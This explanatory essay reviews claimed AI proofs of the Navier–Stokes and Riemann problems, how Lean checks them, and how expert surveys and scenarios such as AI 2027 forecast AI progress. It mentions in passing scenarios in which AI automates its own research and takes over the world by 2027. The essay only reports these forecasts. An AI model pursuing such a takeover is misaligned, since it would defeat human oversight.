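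Other questions would have depended on the form of the answers. The IMO Grand Challenge, which AI researchers and developers of proof software proposed in 2019, required an AI to write its proofs in code that a computer can check. The AI's developers also had to release it before the contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used unreleased models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English. The table shows how the 2025 results would have settled five versions of the question.

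| What the question requires | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A gold-level score within the students' time limit | Yes | Yes |
| A gold-level score that the organisers confirm | No | Yes |
| Proofs that a computer can check | No | No |
| A model released before the contest | No | No |
| Official entry and a medal | No | No |

The exam allows four and a half hours a day, and *DeepMind and OpenAI just won gold* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that both companies' models kept to that limit in 2025. The limit would have mattered more in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, but needed up to three days for some problems and had people translate the problems into code for them. One more point would have been enough for a question about the score, but not for one that required the systems to match the students' conditions.

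In 2021, Yudkowsky complained that the Grand Challenge's rule about releasing the program could cause the question to resolve No even if the capability existed, and he forecast the capability instead.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

Olympiad graders can consult known solutions to the problems. The claims of 2026 concern problems that nobody had solved. These are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered prizes of $1 million each since 2000.

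The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one solves it. Statements A and B say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* claimed proofs of C and D. A proof of C would solve the official problem but leave open whether a flow can break down without any outside force.

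The main idea came from two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they built an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows and combined them into one with a singularity. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth, so their result did not solve the official problem. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, called them the heroes of the story.

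OpenAI's unreleased model removed that last obstacle. The company ran about 10,000 copies as cooperating agents, and they found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Its staff had given different statements to different groups of agents. After the agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used another AI system to pass useful ideas between groups. Port says in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that mathematicians coordinated the work but did not contribute to its content as experts.

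OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the rival company Anthropic. The two had spent about a year on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach, with help from AI models. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof that the frictionless equations can break down under a smooth force. Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work using OpenAI's models. OpenAI denies that anyone there saw the work before its release, but concedes that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped to improve its models. The proof can't show whether OpenAI benefited from the pair's work, because a correct proof would look the same either way.

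### The Riemann proof

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a larger result, concerning the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. The first trillion whole numbers include about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If true, the hypothesis guarantees that the error stays small relative to the size of the numbers, however far one counts. Formally, the hypothesis is that every point where a certain function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly one half.

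Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted points by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point, there are at most 100 points. Checking for repeated zeros takes calculus, and the version Stepanov used has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. The new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

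Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be, while Freedom Bunker credits Claude with the chain itself. Both draw on Alpöge's four-page note, which says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he isn't yet an expert in Claude's part of the argument and that his description of it relies on a machine-written summary. The division of credit therefore rests on the account of one Anthropic employee, published the day after the company's shares began trading. He has less reason than the company's marketing department to exaggerate Claude's contribution, since doing so reduces his own credit.

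Alpöge released the proof only as computer code, which runs to about 17 million lines. Several reports said it would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary writing, but he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What a formal check establishes

Both proofs exist in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms of mathematics. If it accepts the code, the theorem follows from those axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A reader who trusts the checker can skip nearly all of the 17 million lines and study only the final theorem and the definitions it depends on.

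A person still has to read that short part, because Lean cannot check whether the theorem is the famous problem. If someone formalised statement C but forgot to require a smooth force, Lean would accept a proof along the lines of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier work, even though it proves something easier than the Clay problem. Reviewers also have to look for extra assumptions and for steps that the author marked as unfinished.

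For Riemann, most of this work was easy. Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics maintained by Lean users, already had a statement of the hypothesis only a few lines long. Alpöge's claim was therefore judged against wording that neither he nor Claude had chosen, just as a forecast can be judged by criteria that an outside platform sets. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's, and several proof checkers then validated the proof, to guard against a fault in any one checker. On 21 November the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. Hindustan Times had expected the review to take weeks. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, while Alpöge also claims a more general version.

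OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours, and the company published the code with a paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

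If Hansen is right, the problem is solved, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the flow breaks down are reading an argument that Lean has not checked. The proof that Lean accepts is in the code, which has no readable explanation.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, researchers presented another AI-assisted Navier–Stokes result. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that nobody outside the team had checked it. This remark does not refer to OpenAI's September claim.

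People can also disagree about what they have gained from a formally checked proof. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the Riemann proof, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. But he found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it. In October, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit had recommended that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice", with experts guiding the construction of reusable libraries (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). Maynard's reaction suggests why they didn't want formal proof to replace existing practice.

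### The Clay Institute's conditions

The Clay Institute has a slower procedure. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, it considers a prize only under these conditions:

- A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
- At least two years have passed since publication.
- The mathematical community generally accepts the solution.

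The Lean certificate does not replace any of them. Alpöge has no readable paper for a journal to publish, though he says he intends to write one. If a journal published it in June 2027, the institute could not consider a prize before June 2029.

OpenAI has said that it does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. The institute may still award it. Grigori Perelman never claimed the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, but the institute awarded it to him in 2010. He turned it down, partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could raise the same question about credit, and Port notes that the rules allow several people to share a prize.

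The rules do not cover AI. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that they come from "a pre-AI era", and as of December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the Riemann prize. It could accept the proof as correct and still decide that he did too little of the work. A forecast that AI will solve a Millennium problem could therefore come true even if a forecast that the institute will pay for the solution never does.

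### AGMAI's advice on releasing results

By 21 September OpenAI was saying that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. Hairer (2026), another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. AGMAI stresses that it only gives advice and that the companies remain responsible for their decisions.

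In October the group published its advice on the responsible release of AI-generated mathematics. It began by telling companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Otherwise, it warned, mathematics could split into two tiers, with the laboratories ahead of everyone else. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics website, adds that the group asked companies to reveal how they obtained their results.

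On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of overlooking the group's central point. The association is hardly neutral, since its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. OpenAI had also produced many of the results before the group gave any advice, so by then it could only choose whether and how to publish them. Still, the release shows why it matters how results are published, since Roberts' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports that OpenAI later had to correct or withdraw some of the papers.

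OpenAI departed further from the advice on 26 October. It said its model had proved that the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis, which is part of another Millennium problem. But it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Mathematicians have a clear standard for judging proofs, but those outside the committee cannot apply it without seeing the text.

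### The acceptance lag for each claim

The table shows when each result first existed, when its owner declared it, and when outsiders checked it, along with its status in December 2026.

| Claim | Existed | Declared | Outside check | Official acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, OpenAI | July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Before declaration, by graders OpenAI chose | None from the organisers |
| Olympiad, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | 21 July 2025 | Before declaration, by the organisers | 21 July 2025 |
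| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | 5 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | 6 October 2026, by Hansen's team | None from the Clay Institute |
| Riemann, Alpöge and Claude | 16 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | 21 November 2026, by the Lean groups | None from the Clay Institute |

Google DeepMind waited for the organisers before announcing its Olympiad result, so there was no lag between claim and confirmation. For the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the lag was one day if the Lean groups are the judges, and will be more than two years if the Clay Institute is. Perelman posted his first paper on the Poincaré conjecture in November 2002 and the institute awarded the prize in March 2010, a lag of more than seven years. Lean has removed most of the time experts once spent looking for errors, but it does not shorten the institute's waiting period and may not help much with understanding the proof.

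For Navier–Stokes, 28 days passed before Hansen's team published its study, which complicated the claim rather than simply confirming it. On the first day, Fefferman had already spoken of the problem as solved. The lag is zero if his word counts as acceptance, but it hasn't ended if acceptance requires a paper that matches its code.

A forecasting question on whether the Clay Institute will award a prize for either proof by the end of 2027 will almost certainly resolve No, even if both proofs are flawless, because no journal could publish them early enough. Questions about the proofs themselves have resolved much earlier than many people expected. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had thought the Riemann hypothesis would remain unsolved until 2035, and that the leading mathematician Terence Tao suggested in October 2026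 that humans and AI might prove it by 2050. Tao's remark was technically correct, but nobody who heard it would have expected a proof the next month, in November 2026.

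## Expert surveys compared with what happened

Since 2016, several groups have asked large numbers of AI specialists when machines will be able to do particular things. Most of the dates the specialists gave for human-level AI are still decades away, but they also answered questions about narrower tasks, and the forecast dates for many of those tasks have passed.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The table gives the years by which respondents collectively saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and of machines that could fully automate every occupation.

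| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could reach who had recently published in leading AI venues, using two venues at first and six from 2023. To keep people with strong opinions about AI risk from dominating the sample, it paid respondents and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Its *FAQ* argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal for a survey of this size and mentions a comparable survey of AI researchers that got 4 percent. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in 2024 AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people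 it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who reply think like those who don't. AI Impacts found that in 2023 women replied about two-thirds as often as researchers in general and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about one in ten researchers was a woman, so the effect on the results was limited. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also replied less often, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a complete sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The 2024 sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less in the venues AI Impacts uses.

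AI Impacts calculates the dates in the table from the respondents' estimates. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's points and averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices that affect the result.

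The way the survey words its questions also affects the answers. In 2016 it asked some respondents when the chance of HLMI would reach 50 percent, and their median answer was in 40 years. It asked others for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 percent. If both groups had held the same beliefs and expressed them consistently, the second median would have been 50 percent.

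### The move from 2061 to 2042

The forecast date for HLMI moved earlier by only two years between 2016 and 2022. It moved earlier by another 12 years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and by five more years by December 2024. The expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 18, although only eight years had passed.

Part of the large shift in 2023 could come from the change in venues, since AI Impacts surveyed a wider range of researchers. The shift to 2042 is easier to interpret because the 2024 survey used the same six venues as the one before.

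All three revisions moved the date earlier. If forecasters fully account for the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run of revisions in one direction would suggest that they were reacting too slowly. Three revisions are too few to establish this. The revisions do show that researchers no longer believe the 2061 forecast, though it could still prove correct.

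AI Impacts published the latest survey 21 months after it was conducted, so its respondents hadn't seen any of the models of 2025 or 2026. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a much smaller poll of 103 researchers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 percent said AGI already existed, and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years.

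These results make 2042 look very late, but the definitions differ. A system could match a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks long before it could do every task better and more cheaply than anyone. More than half of the same researchers said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who expected AGI within five years must expect the breakthrough by then.

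### All tasks and all occupations

In every AI Impacts survey, respondents expected machines to take decades longer to automate all occupations than to do all tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

This is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do everything an accountant or a nurse does at work. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect all occupations to become automatable no later than HLMI arrives. AI Impacts notes that the two questions always get very different answers. It assigns questions to respondents at random, so the gap can't be due to more sceptical people getting the question about occupations.

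The survey asks when people could build machines to do the work, whether or not anyone uses them. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date but doesn't match the question. Respondents may have thought about deployment anyway, since the word "occupation" brings to mind licences, trade unions and patients who want a human nurse. Or "every task" may have made them think of the kind of task that AI researchers test, while "every occupation" made them think of jobs such as plumber or priest. The survey paper says the reason for such a large gap is unclear.

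If machines surpassed people at every task in 2050, the 2023 survey's date for HLMI would be only three years off, but its date for occupations would be at least 66 years too late. Someone could therefore use the same survey to praise the experts or to mock them, depending on which date they quoted.

The forecast date for occupations also moved 66 years earlier between 2022 and 2024, compared with 17 years for HLMI. A forecast that changes so much in little more than two years probably had little basis. AI Impacts itself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

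### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a person and writing a high-school essay that would get high marks. Respondents estimated how many years it would be before each task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged which tasks AI had achieved by February 2023 and scored the median forecasts. He did this alone, for what he called a quickly written blog post.

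A task counted as feasible in the survey if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore looked for public evidence that an AI system had done the task. He allowed for the extra year by comparing the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI had done after six and a half.

He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. The forecasts implied about 9. This close match hides errors in both directions:

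- The experts gave eight tasks at least a 50 percent chance, which implies about five successes. AI achieved four of them, including winning at poker. It did not win at StarCraft or *Angry Birds*, master Atari games after 20 minutes of training, or fold laundry as well as a person.
- They gave the other 24 tasks less than a 50 percent chance, which implies about four successes. AI achieved six, including writing good Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions.

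Levermore's interpretation is that AI advanced faster than the experts expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

The experts' average Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for someone who always answers 50 percent. Levermore calculated that the score would have worsened to 0.27 if every predicted wait had been 50 percent longer, and to 0.29 if every wait had been a third shorter. The experts were therefore not too early or too late overall.

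It is less clear whether the experts knew which tasks would come first. Levermore reassigned their forecasts to tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31, which suggests that they did know. But he tried only one random assignment, and someone who gave every task the same 28 percent chance (9 out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts.

Levermore's method makes the experts look slightly worse than they were. If they gave a task a 10 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10 percent, though they would probably have given a higher figure.

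### Disputed verdicts

The score depends heavily on a few judgements. Two days after publishing, Levermore changed his verdict on two tasks, and the score went from 0.19 to 0.21.

He now counted one task, playing a game and concisely explaining the moves, as achieved. A commenter supported this verdict by citing Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy. The same commenter had played part of a chess game against ChatGPT, which explained its moves well until it began to make impossible ones. The experts' forecast counted as 10 percent, so the new verdict raised the penalty for this task from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, this increase accounts for the whole change in the score.

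The other task was StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten professional players in 2019, but Levermore decided that AI had not met the survey's standard. This verdict did not affect the score, because the forecast counted as 50 percent, which scores the same whether or not the milestone was met.

The high-school essay is harder to judge. Levermore decided that AI had not achieved it, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 almost certainly existed in February, so the essay was probably feasible in the survey's sense, but Levermore kept to his rule of counting only what was public. Counting the essay as achieved would have worsened the experts' score to 0.24, barely better than always answering 50 percent.

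Another task was to come up with and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The experts gave this a 10 percent chance by 2026 and 50 percent by 2066. The proofs announced in autumn 2026 seem to be about forty years ahead of the median, but people had posed both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. A strict judge would say that AI has done only half the task. The same objection applies to Simon and Newell's 1957 prediction about theorems.

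By mid-2026 the experts' 50 percent dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks, up from 8 when Levermore scored the forecasts. Repeating his scoring now would show much more about the experts' accuracy, and would no longer rely on rounding for most of the tasks.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament between June and October 2022 in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

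Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability, in percent, that each group assigned to the results language models achieved on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5 | 20.1 |

If one includes the Olympiad gold medal, the averages are 24.6 percent for the experts and 9.7 percent for the superforecasters.

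The experts' lead is less impressive than it looks because the four results are closely related. All four depend on the general improvement of language models, and two are about mathematics. If the results were independent, the experts would have given the combination a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence that they understood AI better. But if one underlying surprise explains them all, the right ratio is closer to that for a single question, which ranges from about two to four.

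The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there the superforecasters were closer to the actual results. The median expert thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation turned out to be right.

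Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but there is no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

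The institute also found that the more accurate participants had much the same views as the others about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, so this record can't be used to judge whose predictions about the distant future deserve more trust.

The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. Because the answer depends on one person's judgment, a participant could forecast the technology correctly and still get the question wrong.

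### The newer panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute asks this panel when most of the members will agree that AGI exists.

The panel's experts have again been too cautious on at least one benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competitive programming problems. Their median forecast for the best score on its hard problems in 2026 was 14 percent, and a model has reached 33 percent. But the benchmark's developers keep adding problems, so the two figures may not refer to the same set. If the newer problems are easier, they explain part of the difference.

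In April 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time, from the evaluation organisation METR, was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. METR added a result for Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so participants who answered late could have seen it. Early and late forecasts are therefore not strictly comparable.

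The superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks at this level of reliability by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. In 2022, the superforecasters had been more cautious than the experts. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes about AI, but the two projects also asked different people different questions.

Some of the panel's forecasts are easy to misread. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest to reality. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose the scenario with the fastest progress. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after a reader complained. An expert who expects a quarter of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would answer 25 percent, even if she puts the probability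 of rapid progress at zero.

### Whether experts underestimate AI

The 2022 tournament suggests that forecasters underestimate AI, but the 2016 survey suggests they were about right. The choice of questions probably explains most of the difference. Language models did better than expected in both, but the 2016 survey also covered robots and games, where AI did worse. The tournament's four main AI results were all in areas that suit language models. If the tournament had included questions about laundry and *Angry Birds*, its participants might have looked too optimistic.

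How far ahead people forecast may also matter. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI, which published an analysis of the results, says the survey helps to track a view in which AI automates its own research and then improves rapidly. People interested in that view may have been more likely to take part, so the respondents may not be typical of AI researchers.

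The forecasts that resolve early are also unrepresentative. A question about a benchmark resolves as soon as someone publishes a high enough score, while a question about unemployment or economic growth needs years of data. The early record therefore consists largely of benchmarks, which are also the targets developers work hardest to reach. If forecasters are too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about economic effects, only the first error will be visible for now.

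Studies of ordinary work show less dramatic progress than benchmarks do. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well language models had done text-based tasks from their own line of work. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The study found steady improvement across many kinds of work and little sign of sudden jumps. If the trend continues, it projects success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

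That would be a large change, and it would come much sooner than one might expect from the AI Impacts respondents' date of 2098 for automating every occupation. But the projection covers only text-based tasks done just well enough, and it concerns what the models can do rather than how much employers use them. The 2022 tournament includes questions closer to economic effects, such as labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of American GDP, but they don't resolve until 2030.

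## Forecasts that named 2026

Several well-known people made forecasts about AI with deadlines in 2025 or 2026. Hardly any of the forecasts included a probability, so most can't be given a Brier score, and whether one counts as correct can depend on a single word such as "could" or "probably".

### Kokotajlo's essay of 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a story about how AI would develop in each year up to 2026. It was his best guess at one plausible course of events, and he expected reality to depart from it quickly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviewed him about how the story had held up. The table sorts six of the story's claims.

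| Claim | Year in the essay | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | They do, and Kokotajlo now puts the number in the billions | Right |
| Developers care more about making models run longer before they answer than about making them bigger | 2025 | Reasoning models and agents became the focus | Right |
| The chip shortage starts to let up | 2024 | It got worse, and new factories were late | Wrong |
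| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Meta's program Cicero arguably did so in 2022 | Wrong about the date |
| The internet splits into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda | 2026 | No such split occurred | Wrong |
| AI-powered propaganda becomes much more powerful | 2026 | Those who could measure the effect don't publish it | Unscorable |

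A question about whether AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy by the end of 2025 would have resolved Yes, three years early. Even that answer is debatable, because Kokotajlo recalls that Cicero matched human players only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI.

On propaganda, Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", but he also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anybody realising it. That may be true, but it makes the general claim impossible to score. The predicted split into territories can be scored because people would notice it. In the essay, conservative Christians have their own email program, social network and payment system by 2026.

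The tally depends on which claims are counted. The essay refers in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, but Kamala Harris lost that election. It also predicts that AI products would not accelerate world GDP growth in 2026, which nobody can check until the year's figures come out.

Scott Alexander, who later wrote a scenario with Kokotajlo, said of the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. A detailed story is likely to go wrong somewhere, so three clear failures out of six are less damning than they may look beside that praise. If each of six independent claims had a 70 percent chance of coming true, all six would come true only 12 percent of the time. Kokotajlo asked critics to compare his essay with an equally detailed story of their own from 2021, which is fair, though few people have one. There is also a selection effect,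 because essays that got everything wrong tend to be forgotten.

The essay's most important forecast is not yet due. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said he had stopped at 2026 partly because AI took over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027. Some readers with much longer timelines had found the published part plausible without noticing where he thought it led.

### How AI 2027 has been doing

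Kokotajlo used the same year-by-year method in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, and early in 2026 the forecasters compared those for 2025 with what had happened.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses the comparison as a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that events are happening as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading companies in the scenario reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, so the pace is two divided by six, or roughly a third.

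Other quantities gave very different results:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It reached 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- The length of programming task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve originally published with the scenario. That curve contained an error. Against a central curve from the forecasters' model, the pace was 1.04.

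AI Futures Project grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories, which gave about 65 percent. The mean of the 15 individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent. The forecasters preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what the models can do. That reason is sensible, and choosing the less flattering figure counts in their favour, but the headline number depends heavily on how the predictions are combined.

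They then used the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario was published 21 months before the beginning of 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months of events would take about 32 months. That pace moves the automation of programming to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff pushed these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

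The method works poorly when forecasters learn that they misjudged the starting point. This happened with uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research, where the pace came out at only 17 percent. A reply on Second Thoughts attributes this mostly to a revised estimate of the absolute level. After the scenario appeared, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI, so the forecasters lowered their estimate for early 2025. Suppose they had predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 at the start to 1.5 by December, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.3. Uplift would have grown by the predicted 0.2, but the method would show no progress because uplift had only reached the scenario's starting level.

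The pace also leaves out the scenario's claims that have no number. AI Futures Project judged most of these claims to be on track, but some were easy to get right, such as the description of how companies train models to follow written rules, which was already true when the scenario came out. Others were wrong in ways a pace cannot capture. For example, the leading American company in the scenario is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the real lead was two months at most.

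A more basic problem is that measuring a pace means assuming that events will follow the scenario, only faster or slower. If AI became excellent at programming but never learned to choose good research questions, the pace could stay near 65 percent for years before the forecasters found that the predicted takeoff wasn't coming.

### The revisions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, and used 75 percent for its calculations. Part of the rise from 65 to 75 percent may have come from removing some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been especially slow. The group judged the mid-2026 section mostly a miss, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort as it does in the scenario.

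By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought AI was ahead of the scenario in one important respect, how much it was speeding up AI progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculate from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, which would put it five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. However, METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the overall speed-up was 1.3 times, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2 times.

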